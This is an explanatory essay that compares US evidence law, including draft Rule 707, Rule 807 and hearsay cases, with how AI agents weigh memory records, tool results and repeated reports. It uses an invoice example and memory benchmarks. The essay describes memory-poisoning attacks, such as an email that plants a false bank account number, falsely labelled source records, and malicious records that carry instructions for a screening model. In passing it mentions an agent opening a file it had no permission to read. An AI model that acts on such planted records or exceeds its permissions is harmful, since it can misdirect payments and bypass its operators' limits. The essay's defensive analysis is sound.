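### Draft Rule 707

US rulemakers have been working on a narrower version of this problem since 2023. If an expert witness relies on an AI system, Rule 702's reliability test applies. But the rule doesn't clearly cover output that a party offers alone, or through a witness who, in Furman's example, "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. The hearsay rule probably doesn't cover such output either, since its usual remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

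The rules committee therefore drafted Rule 707. In May 2025 it voted 8–1 to seek comment on the rule, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. This version required "machine-generated evidence" to meet Rule 702's standards if a party offered it without an expert and it would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

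Of the 59 written comments submitted by the deadline, three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters said the draft was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, pointed out that an ordinary computer printout is "machine-generated evidence" if a court takes the words literally. Others feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

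In May 2026 the committee settled on a redraft that applies only to artificial intelligence and no longer mentions simple instruments. The party offering the output would have to show that it:

- will help the judge or jury;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods; and
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

This would ordinarily require an expert. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. Facts that a court can accept by judicial notice, such as distances on Google Maps, would be exempt.

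The draft's official note says that neither a certificate under Rule 902(13) nor proof under Rule 901(b)(9) would be enough. It tells judges to consider whether someone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce its output.

The Justice Department still preferred no rule. Its representative said that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts and that judges could already demand whatever foundation they needed. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished a program that copies a phone's contents from one that analyses the copy to work out who knows whom. The first might need no expert, but the second does work that an expert would normally do.

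Some critics wanted AI to have its own standards, separate from those for human experts. The committee's drafter objected that the same output would then face different tests depending on whether an expert presented it. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would drop the link to experts and extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. According to the abstract reprinted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the hearsay exceptions would then separate good AI evidence from bad. Roth argued in 2017 that the hearsay rule would be hard to adapt to machines because it depends on the oath and cross-examination.

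The committee put off a decision until its October 2026 symposium, as it did with its draft on deepfakes. Lawyers for Civil Justice wanted the symposium to also consider whether a jury could properly test AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. The committee was due to meet on October 15 in Boston, and no finished rule has followed. Law360 attributes the difficulty to the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and disagreement over how to define AI. The redraft needs a new round of public comment, so it can't take effect before December 2029. The committee that must approve publication next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*.

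Record A would fall outside the redraft even if it were in force, because an accounting entry isn't an expert opinion. Owens's distinction is still useful for agents. "The software sent $18,400 on March 3" reports an event, while "this invoice is probably a duplicate" is a conclusion. An agent should not trust the conclusion as much as the report merely because both came from the same tool.

### How agents treat tool results

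Memory systems differ in how much they trust tools. Aegis treats a tool's output as no more trustworthy than a web page, while Louck's design lets trusted tools confirm a value.

Trusting every result from a company's own tool is dangerous even if the tool never malfunctions. In Louck's attacks through trusted tools, the tools worked correctly but the data was false. The Law Commission thought section 69 had missed this problem.

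In Kwon's tests, models were no more willing to act on a flat statement when it was attributed to a forged "system of record", so they seem to presume that a record is correct even when no machine is named as its source. The staff directory that Kwon added as a second source was always right, so the tests can't show whether an agent would notice an outdated one.

Treating all tool output as untrusted also causes problems. A purchasing agent that couldn't rely on its accounting software would have to ask a clerk about every invoice, and the clerk would probably check the same software.

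### Testing record A

Record A is a copy of what the accounting tool returned on an earlier day. To rely on it now, the agent has to presume that the entry was correct then and that nothing has changed since. A new query tests the second presumption. If the bank has returned the payment and the software has recorded this, the new result will show it.

The new query can't test the first presumption, because a program that matched the payment to the wrong invoice will give the same wrong answer again. A sub-postmaster who printed the Horizon figures a second time would have seen any error repeated. To detect that kind of error, the agent needs a record the accounting software didn't produce, such as the bank's list of transactions.

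Invoice 2207 is waiting for payment even though record A shows that the company paid it on March 3, which is already a reason to look. Delmar may have sent a second copy by mistake, the bank may have returned the money, or the software may be wrong. As with the branches, the conflict puts this invoice in a small group where errors are more likely than usual.

What the agent needs to know also depends on what it is about to do. Record A justifies holding the payment for a day while the agent checks, because a short delay does little harm and paying twice could cost $18,400. It doesn't justify refusing to pay when Delmar writes that the money never arrived.

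### When to presume, and when to stop

An agent can't verify every tool result, so it has to presume that some are correct. A reasonable presumption would apply only if trusted software has labelled the record as the tool's output, the record describes an event rather than a conclusion, and somebody has recently compared the tool's results with an independent source.

That comparison doesn't need to be large. Suppose a clerk checks 300 randomly chosen payment entries against bank statements and finds no errors. If 1% of all entries were wrong, a sample that size would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably below 1%. This check covers only payment entries, so the company would need another one for stock levels or delivery dates, even if the same software records them.

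The presumption should end as soon as there is a specific sign that the record may be wrong. The agent shouldn't need proof of a fault, which it usually can't get. It should then treat the record as unconfirmed, not false, and look for an independent source. A stranger's email claiming that the accounting software is broken shouldn't end the presumption by itself, but it can be a reason to check the logs.

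Horizon shows that a right to challenge a record is of little use without the means to challenge it. Somebody has to keep logs that would show any sign that should defeat the presumption.

| Sign that record A may be wrong | Log that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The bank returned the payment | The bank's list of transactions, kept outside the accounting software |
| The query failed and the agent stored an older answer | Every request and the exact response, with times, including failed requests |
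| The supplier of the software has changed it since the last check | The software version, stored with each response |
| Somebody altered the entry | A history of edits, including those by the software company's own staff |
| The same fault has affected other entries | A list of known faults that customers can read |

The court in the American Express bankruptcy case called for some of the same controls, such as a log of changes. The last two rows matter most after Horizon because they cover what Fujitsu could see and sub-postmasters couldn't. A company can't create either of these itself, so it may have to ask for both in its contract with the software supplier.

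The logs also have to be open to the person who would lose from an error. If Delmar says it never received the money, the clerk who handles the complaint should be able to read the bank's list and the tool's exact response without going through the agent. If the logs don't exist, the agent shouldn't count the absence of reported faults in the tool's favour. Instead, before refusing to pay Delmar, it should have the clerk confirm with the bank that the $18,400 arrived.

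## Corroboration and repetition

The bank's confirmation that the $18,400 arrived is useful because it comes from outside the accounting software. Lawyers call such supporting evidence corroboration. An agent's memory may hold many records that agree, but some may be copies, which don't corroborate the original.

### Supporting evidence and Rule 807

Rule 807 lets a judge admit hearsay that no specific exception covers. The statement must have sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness and prove its point better than any other evidence the proponent could reasonably obtain, and the proponent must give the other side notice. To assess trustworthiness, the judge considers the circumstances in which the person made the statement and "evidence, if any, corroborating the statement" (reprinted by the study website Crushendo in *Federal Rules of Evidence – Rule 807*). A statement can therefore qualify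 without corroboration, but the judge must consider any that exists. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2020) dates the requirement to consider corroboration to a 2019 amendment.

The U.S. Supreme Court had taken the opposite view of corroboration in *Idaho v. Wright* (1990), a case about a defendant's constitutional right to confront witnesses. A jury had convicted Laura Wright of sexual offences against her two young daughters. The younger daughter could not testify, so the jury heard what she had told a doctor. The doctor had asked leading questions and had not recorded the interview on video. The trial judge trusted the girl's account partly because there was medical evidence of abuse and her sister had named the same people.

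The Supreme Court held that this supporting evidence could not count. The circumstances in which the person made the statement had to make the hearsay trustworthy, and relying on other evidence would be "bootstrapping". A statement made under duress, for example, may happen to be true, but the duress gives no reason to believe it. The Court also warned that a jury may take partial corroboration as proof of a child's whole account. Medical evidence, for instance, can show that someone abused the child without showing who did it.

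Four justices dissented, arguing that corroboration is one of the best ways to tell whether a statement is trustworthy. The Court abandoned the constitutional test behind *Wright* in 2004, and the evidence rules have moved towards the dissenters' view. In 2024, rulemakers made the same change to the exception for statements against the speaker's own interest, and the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025) reports that a committee voted unanimously to follow them.

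An agent should normally count corroboration, as Rule 807 does, because its task is to determine whether a claim is true. But the warning about partial corroboration applies to agents too. Suppose the email behind record B correctly gives the number and amount of invoice 2207. Both details match the company's books, but they don't support the new account number, which is the only part a thief would need to invent. The agent should therefore look for corroboration of the detail it is about to act on.

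### Repeating or changing a story

In *Tome v. United States* (1995), prosecutors accused a divorced father of abusing his daughter. The defence said the girl had made up the story so that she could live with her mother. To support her testimony, prosecutors called six witnesses who repeated what she had told them. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that such statements could rebut the charge that this motive led her to lie only if she had made them before the motive arose. The same motive could explain any statements she made afterwards, however many people she told.

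The rule about timing suits agents well. If the purchasing agent suspects that an email planted a false account number in its memory, ten notes written after the email don't help confirm the number. A note with the same number from the previous year would be much better evidence, because the email can't have influenced it.

Courts have applied a different rule to witnesses who change their story. Under the old Rule 801(d)(1)(A), a party could use a witness's earlier inconsistent statement to prove that its contents were true only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury at a trial or similar proceeding. Other inconsistent statements could be used only to attack the witness's credibility. Judges had to explain this distinction to jurors, who found it confusing.

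The new text drops the condition about perjury but requires that the witness testify and that the other side be able to ask about the earlier statement. The U.S. Supreme Court ordered the change to take effect on December 1, 2026. According to the U.S. Courts, such amendments take effect on schedule unless Congress acts.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Minutes of the Meeting of May 2, 2025* (2025) record an 8–1 vote for the change. Twenty-two state jurisdictions already had broader rules than the federal one. The Justice Department voted in favour but considered it a close call, because questioning a witness long after a statement isn't the same as questioning them at the time. The committee added to its official note that the rule "governs admissibility not sufficiency", so an earlier statement that reaches the jury may still be too weak to prove a case.

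For an agent, Delmar's old account number is the equivalent of a prior inconsistent statement, which is another reason for a memory system to keep it.

### A statement that supports itself

*Bourjaily*, the 1987 decision that set the standard of proof for preliminary facts, also dealt with a circular argument. An informant had recorded Angelo Lonardo talking about a friend who wanted to buy cocaine. Federal agents arrested William Bourjaily in a parking lot after Lonardo put the drugs in his car. Prosecutors could use Lonardo's words against Bourjaily if the two men were conspirators, and those words were part of the evidence for the conspiracy.

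The Supreme Court let the judge consider the statements in deciding whether there was a conspiracy. It did not decide whether they would have been enough on their own, because the events in the parking lot supported them. Under a 1997 amendment to Rule 801(d)(2), the judge must consider such a statement, but it can't establish the conspiracy by itself. The same limit applies to proving that the speaker was a party's employee or had authority to speak for the party.

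The same rule applies to a record that describes its own source. If an email says it comes from Delmar's accounts department, the agent can count that claim as evidence alongside other signs, such as the email being a reply to an earlier message. But the claim alone can't establish where the email came from, and a note that ends "confirmed by accounts" doesn't prove that anyone in accounts confirmed it.

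### The arithmetic of independent reports

The value of a second report can be calculated with odds. Suppose the purchasing agent thinks there is a 20% chance that Delmar is approved for rush orders, which is odds of 1 to 4. Another agent then reports that Delmar is approved. If such a report is four times as likely when the approval exists as when it doesn't, its likelihood ratio is 4. The rule for updating is

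new odds = old odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

where each LR is the likelihood ratio of one report, given the reports already counted.

| Evidence | Combined ratio | Odds | Chance that Delmar is approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One report | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Three independent reports | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Three copies of one report | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

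A copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 because it would appear whether or not the approval existed. An agent that counts three copies as three separate reports would be 94% sure that the approval existed when it should be 50% sure.

Many reports fall between these extremes. Suppose an agent that checks for itself reports an approval 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't. A second agent copies the first agent's report half the time and checks for itself otherwise. If the first agent reports an approval, the second will too with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the approval exists and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it doesn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, so the second report would raise a 50% chance that the approval exists to only 60%. A fully independent second report would raise it to 80%.

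Reports can also be dependent when nobody copies, because the people or programs behind them make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine language models from seven families. In the main test, the models judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes with a standard formula:

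n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n is about 2.2. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was hardly better than the best single model (72.0% against 71.8%). Several of these models are now old, and the sample included many items on which people disagree, so current models might do better on clearer questions. Still, a second model that reads the same email shouldn't count as a full second source.

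### Six agents with a shared memory

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents read and repeat one another's claims. In the live part of its Correlated Promotion Benchmark, published in September, six agents worked for six rounds with a shared memory. In each round, an agent received any documents assigned to it, read the shared memory, and proposed claims to add, listing the sources for each. An admission policy then either stored each claim, asked for more evidence, kept it private or abstained.

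All the stories were fictional, so the researchers knew which claims were true and which documents were copies. In one, two web pages named different people as the new head of a county board, and two rounds later a local register settled which name was correct. At the end, another copy of the agents' model, called the consumer, answered a question using only the shared memory.

The researchers ran 100 such set-ups with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. They compared eight policies, and the table shows five of them. Each range spans the results for the four models, and the last column counts only stories that had a true answer.

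| Policy | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Consumer gave the false answer | Consumer gave the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Store a claim if a cited source supports it and nothing contradicts it | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Let a language model decide | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Require two independent sources | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
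| Require a recent source of an authoritative type, with no contradiction | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

With every model, requiring two independent sources blocked true claims more often than false ones. In the 60 basic set-ups, this policy stored nothing. Some of those stories contained independent corroboration, but the researchers had given it to a different agent. The policy checked the sources listed with each claim, so it probably never counted the two together. The false claims it admitted came from stories with reworded copies, which outnumbered stories with an independent second source for a true claim. The size of the gap between true and false claims therefore depends on the mix of stories, but the policy's low rate of correct answers is still a serious drawback.

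The policy based on source type did best overall, but it worked only where the story supplied an authoritative document. It led to correct answers in 90% of the stories about conflicting claims and the same share of those about agreement. In a third group, called mixed, agents had to combine a background fact with later information. None of these stories had a document of an authoritative type, so the policy stored nothing and the consumer answered none of the questions.

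### What a false record does once stored

When the shared memory held one false belief and no competing true one, the consumer asserted it in 97–99% of probes, depending on the model. The test made this likely, because its instructions described the shared beliefs as vetted and told the consumer to use nothing else. But many agents work under similar conditions, with memory as their only source for a past event. When the memory was empty, the consumer said it didn't know.

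The consumer did much better when a true belief accompanied the false one, giving only the false answer in 15% of 160 probes. It sometimes gave both answers, and when those are included, the false value appeared in 16% of Claude's answers and 60% of Qwen's. When three or more false beliefs accompanied one true belief, the consumer gave only the false answer in 42% of cases, though there were only 24 such cases. Kwon's staff directory similarly gave agents a second source for access decisions.

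Li and colleagues also stopped the agents from reading the shared memory while still letting them write to it. With Claude, proposed claims fell from 8.3 to 2.2 per set-up, so about three quarters of them had depended on the agents reading one another's claims. The number of false beliefs stored barely changed, from 28 to 27, because the original documents were enough to get them stored under this policy. The researchers did not test whether the extra agreement would do more harm under a policy that counts supporters.

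Removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem. When Li and colleagues used Mem0 as the shared memory, it merged 67% of the admitted claims in the Gemma runs and 86% in the Llama runs. Most of these merges combined a new false claim with a false belief already in memory, so the false belief remained.

### Why similar wording can't show who copied whom

Similar wording is a poor sign of copying, because two people who independently read the same payment date will write almost the same sentence, and someone who copies a sentence can change every word. Matching notes also don't show who copied whom, since either agent may have copied the other, or both may have copied a third document.

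Li and colleagues tested this by giving one agent two sources in the same round. The second source was either a word-for-word copy of the first, a reworded copy or an independent restatement. The table shows how often each policy stored the claim.

| Second source | Claim | Require two sources, judging copies by wording | Require an authoritative type | Perfect knowledge of who copied whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
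| Exact copy | False | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exact copy | True | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded copy | False | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded copy | True | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent restatement | False | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Independent restatement | True | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The policy that identified copies by wording caught exact copies but accepted most reworded ones as new evidence. A variant that compared meaning stored only 10% of the false claims with reworded copies. But grouping sources by meaning can miss real corroboration. If Delmar and its bank separately confirm the same account number, their messages mean the same thing but should count as two sources.

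The policy based on source type rejected reworded copies only when they were labelled as coming from the web. When the researchers labelled the same false copies as register documents, the consumer repeated the false claim in 70% of set-ups. Source-type labels need the same protection as any other origin label.

Perfect knowledge of copying kept out every copy but still let in 95% of false claims that an independent source had restated, because two separate sources can both be wrong. Each percentage comes from only 20 to 40 set-ups, so small differences mean little.

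Asking the agents what they had copied did not work. The instructions told them to declare any shared belief behind a claim, but Qwen's agents declared none for any of their 78 claims in the basic set-ups. The software can log which records an agent retrieved, but an agent may not use every record it retrieves. The log is still useful, because an agent that reported a claim without first retrieving it is less likely to have copied it.

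### Estimating the number of sources

Exact copying histories are often missing, so some researchers estimate them. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) describes GovMem, a policy that groups observations that share a prompt, tool or earlier event, and looks for counterevidence. GovMem then stores the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person.

In a synthetic test, a system that simply counted repetitions had an error rate of 59.7%, measured as the share of stored items that should not have been stored. GovMem's error rate was 4.0%, but it sent 15% of candidates to a person. On 120 candidates from the researchers' own projects, GovMem's error rate was 3.2%, but it sent 69% to a person and directly stored only 45% of the good ones. A simpler rule, which sent every candidate without independent support to a person, had a similar error rate (3.3%), stored 88% of the good candidates,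 and sent fewer to a person (49%).

The researchers then had people review 133 candidates that looked important or suspicious, taken from the logs of coding agents. None was safe to store automatically. Eleven had passed an earlier check for verification, but the supposed proof was usually routine output from a testing program, a file listing or the agent's own account of its work. The two reviewers never both approved a candidate, though they initially agreed on only 59% of the labels. Most of their disagreements were over whether to reject a candidate or look at it again.

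Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Majority*, apply a similar idea when the agent retrieves records. Their system, CAMA, estimates which hidden source each record came from, using the question, the records' content and any known links between them. It works like this:

1. CAMA assigns each record a probability of belonging to each of up to six sources.
2. It measures each source's presence by the one record most firmly assigned to it, so further copies add nothing.
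3. It averages the support for an answer within each source, then combines the sources according to their estimated reliability.
4. If there are too few sources or the answers are too close, it searches again or follows a link back to an earlier record.

The estimated number of independent sources, in the setting the researchers used, is

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where each p is one source's share of the total presence. Suppose ten records are copies from one source and an eleventh comes from another. A majority vote would count ten against one. CAMA, if it sorts them correctly, gives each source a share of 0.5, so N = 1 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2.

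On one benchmark, CAMA found the correct answer in 71.2% of cases where copies outnumbered the evidence for it, compared with 33.5% for majority voting and 60.7% for the best competing system. Without known links between records, CAMA's accuracy fell to 63.4%, so it could still infer a good deal from other information. But the researchers made the copies themselves by paraphrasing and summarizing, and they trained CAMA on similar examples. An attacker who plants several records that seem to agree, as in Louck's tests, might write them differently.

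### When to ask for a second source

An agent can store a fact with its origin and ask for support when it is about to act on it. It shouldn't require two sources before storing the fact, because Li and colleagues' results show how much true information such a rule can lose, and many facts in a company's memory will only ever have one source.

How much support the agent needs depends on the action. To pay an invoice, the company might want to be 99% sure of the account number, which is odds of 99 to 1. If the agent starts at odds of 1 to 4, it needs a combined likelihood ratio of 396. That would take five independent reports with a ratio of 4 each, since four would give only 256. A single confirmation would also be enough if it was 400 times as likely when the account number was right as when it was wrong. A strong source is therefore more useful than several weak ones, so the agent should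 look for one.

A single record of the user's request is enough to book an aisle seat. The agent should ask for a second source when a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse and the first source could easily be wrong or dishonest. It should also ask when two records conflict, as the payment entry and the waiting invoice do.

The agent can decide whether something counts as a second source by asking whether it would have looked the same if the first source had been wrong. These examples concern Delmar's new account number.

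| Possible second source | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Another agent's note, written after reading record B | No, because it would repeat a false number |
| A second email from the same Delmar address | No, because a thief who controls the mailbox could send both |
| A second model's opinion that the email is genuine | Only a little, because it sees the same email and may make the same mistake |
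| A correct invoice number in the email | No, because it supports a different detail |
| A payment record from before the email, with the same account number | Yes, because the email can't have influenced it |
| A call to Delmar on a number the company already had | Yes, unless the thief also controls that telephone line |

If the agent can't tell whether two records are independent, it should count them as one source. This may lead to an unnecessary phone call, but counting copies as separate sources could send $18,400 to a thief.

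Record C needs no second source if the agent can read the manager's approval, because the approval is the original and record C only summarizes it.

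## Where the analogy fails

The idea that agents should borrow courts' rules for their memory rests on an argument with six premises:

1. Courts and agents both act on records of events they did not see.
2. Someone screens the records before the decider sees them.
3. An opponent tests the records that get through.
4. The rules help the decider find the truth.
5. The question concerns a past event, and the decider answers it once.
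6. Excluding some records does more good than harm.

If all six premises hold for agents as well as courts, agents need the same rules. Premise 1 clearly holds, but the others are doubtful for agents, and some aren't always true of courts either.

A difference between courts and agents justifies dropping a rule only if it removes the reason for the rule. If the reason still applies but agents lack the means courts use to carry it out, the rule needs to be adapted.

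### Screening before the decider sees the record

A judge can rule on a letter while the jurors are out of the room, so they never see it if the judge excludes it. When an agent reads a record to decide whether to use it, the record is already in the agent's input and may affect the answer even if the agent rejects it.

Courts have the same difficulty when a judge sits without a jury. The judge may have to read a disputed record, rule it inadmissible and then decide the case as if the record did not exist. The Supreme Court presumes that judges can do this. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) counts 3,227 civil trials without a jury in US federal courts in the year to September 2003, compared with 2,603 with one.

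To test that presumption, the researchers gave 265 judges short invented cases and asked them to rule. Some judges received only admissible evidence, while others also received information they were legally required to ignore.

| What the judges had to ignore | Ruling | Judges who didn't see it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demand to settle an injury claim for $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
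| A demand to settle the claim for $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| A private talk between the plaintiff and his lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| A confession that police took after refusing the suspect a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |
| The drugs and gun that a police search turned up | Found enough grounds for the search | 23.9% | 27.7% |

Both settlement demands changed the awards, though the median moved less than the average. It fell from $600,000 to $500,000 with the low demand and rose from $700,000 to $1 million with the high one.

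In the private conversation, the plaintiff, who claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit, said he had been too nervous to ask for it. Of the judges who themselves ruled that the law protected this conversation, 29.2% found for him, compared with 25% of the 12 judges who admitted it as evidence. Judges who excluded the conversation therefore decided the case much like those who admitted it.

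The differences for the confession and the search could easily be due to chance, so the judges may have managed to ignore both. But the test for the search had only about a 20% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points. The researchers suggest that judges may use rules of thumb to answer familiar questions about searches, in which case the drugs and the gun would have little influence on them.

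Jurors also have trouble ignoring what they have heard. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Telling jurors to disregard evidence did not remove its effect on their verdicts. In a passage reprinted in Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, the researchers call the remaining effect small but "quite robust". Evidence against a defendant kept more of its effect if the judge gave no reason for excluding it or said the police had obtained it illegally.

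The kind of evidence matters too. Jurors in experiments by Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) could ignore neutral evidence but not unusual evidence.

Nobody has found a dependable way to get jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence. In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) combined four methods: they asked mock jurors to commit in advance to disregarding the evidence, asked them for advice to future jurors, explained why the evidence was unsound, and raised suspicion about why the prosecutor had introduced it. In their second experiment, 37.2% of people who received all four convicted the defendant, compared with 46.5% of those who received only the usual instruction. That difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes the direction of the result in advance. The experiment was also a weak test because the inadmissible evidence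 had barely changed the verdicts even without the four methods.

Language models may be better than people at ignoring a record they have seen. In the scenarios from *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, having a record in their input did not make GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash more likely to repeat it. But a record can change an answer without appearing in it, just as the settlement demands shifted the judges' awards.

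Keeping the record away from the agent would be safer. Sinnott-Armstrong (2006), in *Which Evidence Law?*, points out that a second judge could rule on admissibility so that the trial judge never hears the excluded evidence, but considers this too cumbersome for overburdened courts. In software, a separate program can easily screen each record and send the agent only those that pass.

The screening program doesn't need a language model when the test depends on a label, such as who owns the record. If it uses one, that model should have no tools and no write access to memory, because a malicious record may contain instructions aimed at the model. Even a separate screening program can't recognize a false fact that looks like a true one.

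A developer can also restart an agent without the record, which is impossible with a judge. The nearest equivalent in court is a mistrial, which Sandberg and colleagues say courts are extremely hesitant to order because of the cost. An agent can repeat a task in a fresh session for the price of running the model. Repeating the task several times with the record and several times without it would also show whether the record affects the decision. The reruns have to happen before the agent acts, and sessions without the record must also leave out any notes the agent wrote after reading it.

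The reason for screening records therefore applies to agents at least as strongly as to judges. But something other than the agent has to do the screening, because telling the agent to ignore a record repeats a method that worked poorly in court.

### Testing by an opponent

Cross-examination lets a lawyer ask what a witness meant, how they know it and whether they have a reason to lie. An agent usually can't test a memory record this way, because the session that produced it has ended and whoever supplied the information may be out of reach.

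The lack of an opponent also changes who suffers from a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* describes a theory that rules excluding evidence determine who bears the risk of error. A court that excludes hearsay protects the opponent from losing because of a statement they had no chance to question. When an agent relies on a false record, the loss may fall on a supplier or customer who doesn't know the record exists.

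In one respect, however, agents can be less suspicious than courts. Parties to a lawsuit have a strong incentive to collect and filter information, as Nance notes in *Missing Evidence*. A court sees what each side chose to show, though the other side can supply what is missing. The purchasing agent's accounting software can be wrong, but there is little reason to suspect that somebody selected its entries to mislead. An outside email deserves more suspicion, because its sender may want something from the agent.

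An agent has partial substitutes for cross-examination. The simplest is to go back and question the source. If a colleague wrote that the Leeds office has moved, the agent can ask how they know and whether the move has already happened. These questions are more likely to expose a mistake than "Is this correct?", because a colleague who misread the announcement would probably answer yes to that.

A source that isn't a person can also help, as the staff directory did in Kwon's tests, provided it is independent of the record in question.

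A developer can use a second model to challenge the agent in place of the absent opponent, but models tend to make the same mistakes, so the challenger needs evidence that the agent did not consider. It also needs an assigned position, because it lacks the stake that makes an opponent in court look for weaknesses. A developer could instruct it to make the best case against a payment and require the agent to answer with evidence before the payment goes through.

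If a model wrote the record, a developer can go further and rerun the old session. Record C, for example, may have wrongly combined a message approving Delmar as a supplier with another about rush delivery. To check, the developer could remove the rush delivery message from the model's saved input and see what the model writes. If it now writes only that Delmar is approved, the model probably added "for rush orders" by combining the two messages, without any manager having given that approval.

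This resembles Roth's proposal to test machines with different inputs, and a lawyer can't do it with a human witness. It works only if the same version of the model is still available, and it tests how the model reached its conclusion, not whether the messages were true.

None of these substitutes would justify a general ban on hearsay in memory. Courts can exclude an absent person's statement partly because a party may be able to bring that person to court. An agent that rejected every record whose source it couldn't cross-examine would reject nearly its whole memory. The agent should still ask the questions behind the ban before taking a high-stakes action.

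### Rules with other purposes

Wistrich and colleagues distinguish two reasons for excluding relevant evidence. Some rules aim at accuracy, such as Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence that would mislead the jury. Others protect something else, even if that makes the court less likely to find the truth. In the invented case about the film studio, the best evidence was the plaintiff's conversation with his lawyer. The law protects such conversations so that people will speak frankly to their lawyers.

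The rule against using settlement offers is similar, because it encourages the parties to negotiate openly. Courts uphold the right to a lawyer by excluding confessions that police obtained by ignoring a suspect's request for one, even when the suspect is plainly guilty. The defendant's right to confront witnesses is partly a matter of fairness, and the experiments on hearsay suggest that the public sees it that way.

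A developer whose only goal is accuracy has no reason to copy these rules, but many agents have other goals too. Suppose an office assistant learns from an employee's private message that the employee is looking for another job. The information is true and useful for planning next year's staffing. But if the assistant uses it that way, people will stop confiding in the assistant, much as clients would stop confiding in lawyers.

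When courts exclude unlawfully obtained evidence, police have less reason to break the rules. A similar rule could make sense for an agent that read a file it had no permission to open. A language model may not respond to that incentive, but the people who deploy it may, because they have less reason to tolerate an agent that exceeds its permissions if they can't use what it finds.

These are decisions about privacy and permission that a company should make openly. They don't follow from any need to find out whether a record is true.

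#### Learning from past behaviour

The limits on character evidence conflict more directly with agent memory. Rule 404 generally bars a party from using someone's past wrongdoing to show that they have a certain character and so probably did the same thing again. Prosecutors could use Guy Huddleston's earlier sale of cheap televisions to show that he knew the videocassettes were stolen, but not that he was the sort of person who deals in stolen goods.

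The rule against character evidence can be justified even if past behaviour is useful as evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that a person's character and past conduct are irrelevant to what they did on a particular occasion. The objection to using them may be moral, since the law is reluctant to "give a dog a bad name and hang him for it".

An agent with experience memory predicts future behaviour from past behaviour. If Delmar delivered three of its last four orders late, the purchasing agent should expect the next delivery to be late and allow more time. A general ban on such predictions would remove most of the benefit of storing experiences. In tests by Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, agents that kept full logs of earlier tasks did much better than agents with no memory.

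Courts are more permissive about routine behaviour than about character. Rule 406 allows evidence of a person's habit or an organization's routine practice to show that they acted the same way on a particular occasion. A long record of how Delmar handles its orders is closer to evidence of routine practice than to a judgment of anyone's character. Four orders would probably be too few to prove a habit in court, but an agent deciding only how much time to allow needs less proof.

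The moral objection still applies when a record accuses a person. Suppose parts go missing from the warehouse, and the agent's memory notes that one clerk was disciplined for theft years ago. The agent might name the clerk as the likely culprit, and managers might believe it. A 1985 study quoted by Temple Law School found the same danger with juries. A defendant's criminal record made conviction more likely, and the judge's instructions did not correct this.

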